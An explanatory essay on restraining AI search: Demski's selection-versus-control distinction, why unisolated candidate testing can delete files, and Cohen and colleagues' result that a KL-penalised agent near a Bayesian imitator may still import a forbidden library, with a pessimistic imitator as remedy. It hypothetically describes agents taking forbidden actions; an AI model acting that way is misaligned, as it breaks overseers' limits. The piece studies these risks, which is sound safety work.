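People in these disputes use "search" and "optimisation" for rather different processes. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues for splitting optimisation into two clusters, selection and control, which he illustrates with examples instead of defining formally. He was responding to an article that considered only selection when discussing *mesa-optimisers*, learned models that themselves carry out optimisation.

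*Control vs Selection*, a later post by another writer, uses Demski's example of a heat-seeking missile to explain the difference. The missile is an example of control because it keeps steering toward more heat and follows only one path. Selection would be more like having a device that could teleport someone to any point in space and back, so they could try many places before settling on one. The post also associates selection with work done in the optimiser's mind rather than in the world.

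Best-of-n is selection, at least when the scorer only reads the candidates. Discarded answers have no effect, and a person can inspect the chosen answer before using it. An agent that edits files as it works is closer to control, since it can't discard an action it has already taken. Chess programs and Khattar and colleagues' robot combine the two by selecting among simulated futures, acting, and then selecting again.

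Isolation matters for safety when a scorer has to run candidates to rate them. Suppose one program in 10,000 deletes files outside its own folder. A system that runs 10,000 programs without isolating them will probably run at least one that does this. Better ranking can't prevent the damage, because it happens when the program is tested, before it is ranked.

One critic of Demski's distinction prefers to ask whether a system searches internally or only behaves as if it were optimising something. That question may suit language model agents better, because an agent that looks like a controller from outside may compare many options in its reasoning before each action. Researchers could vary the number of options per step and the number of steps separately. If violations depend mainly on one of them, developers can use Demski's distinction to decide what to limit. If violations depend only on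 the total number of options considered, the distinction adds little.

### Staying close to an imitator

Another way to restrain a search is to keep its output close to what a trusted person would do. Developers can't usually consult the person about every action, so they use a model trained to imitate the person. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a search kept close to the imitator may still produce actions the person would never take.

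The argument concerns a *Bayesian imitator*, which predicts a person's actions by taking a weighted average of the predictions of several hypotheses about how the person behaves. Some hypotheses may agree on everything the person has done so far and differ only about a new situation, so past data can't rule out the wrong ones. Suppose a wrong hypothesis, which predicts that the person would take forbidden actions in the new situation, still has weight w. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that this hypothesis gives it. An agent that behaves exactly as the hypothesis predicts therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most log(1/w), however long it continues.

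For w = 1/1,000, that limit is 6.9, or less than 0.007 per action over a thousand actions. The total stays small because each forbidden action raises the probability the imitator assigns to the wrong hypothesis, and therefore to further forbidden actions. A penalty on the divergence may be too weak to outweigh a high reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy that builds on a *pessimistic* imitator from 2022 work by Cohen and others. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis still under serious consideration assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. The table shows a case with two such hypotheses, A with a weight of 99% and B with 1%.

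| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the date-sorting code from scratch | 70% | 50% | 69.8% | 50% |
| Decline the task | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Import the forbidden library | 0% | 20% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

If hypothesis A is true, the person would never import the library. But a pool of 1,000 draws from the Bayesian imitator would have an 86% chance of containing a program that imports it, while a pool from the pessimistic imitator would never contain one. The caps on best-of-n and quantilizers don't fix this, because they limit a program's probability to a multiple of its probability in the distribution the system samples from, which may already be higher than the person's.

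Cohen and colleagues say that ordinary regularisation avoids actions the person is known never to take, while their version also avoids actions the person *might* never take. With a cautious enough setting, the pessimistic imitator will, with high probability, make any action no more likely than the trusted person would. A penalty for departing from the imitator is then at least as strict as one for departing from the person's own policy. This doesn't help with rules that the person sometimes breaks.

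A drawback is that the system may keep needing human help. When the remaining hypotheses disagree a lot, there may be no policy that stays close to the pessimistic imitator, because the imitator leaves little probability for acting without help. The guarantee is also theoretical, and real language models at best roughly approximate a Bayesian imitator.

Researchers could test this argument on such models by putting a model and the people it imitates in situations that the training data doesn't cover, and comparing how often each breaks a rule. If the model breaks rules more often, and a stronger search widens the gap despite a KL penalty, that would support Cohen and colleagues. If the model stays at or below the human rate, an ordinary imitator may be good enough, and asking for help would be hard to justify.
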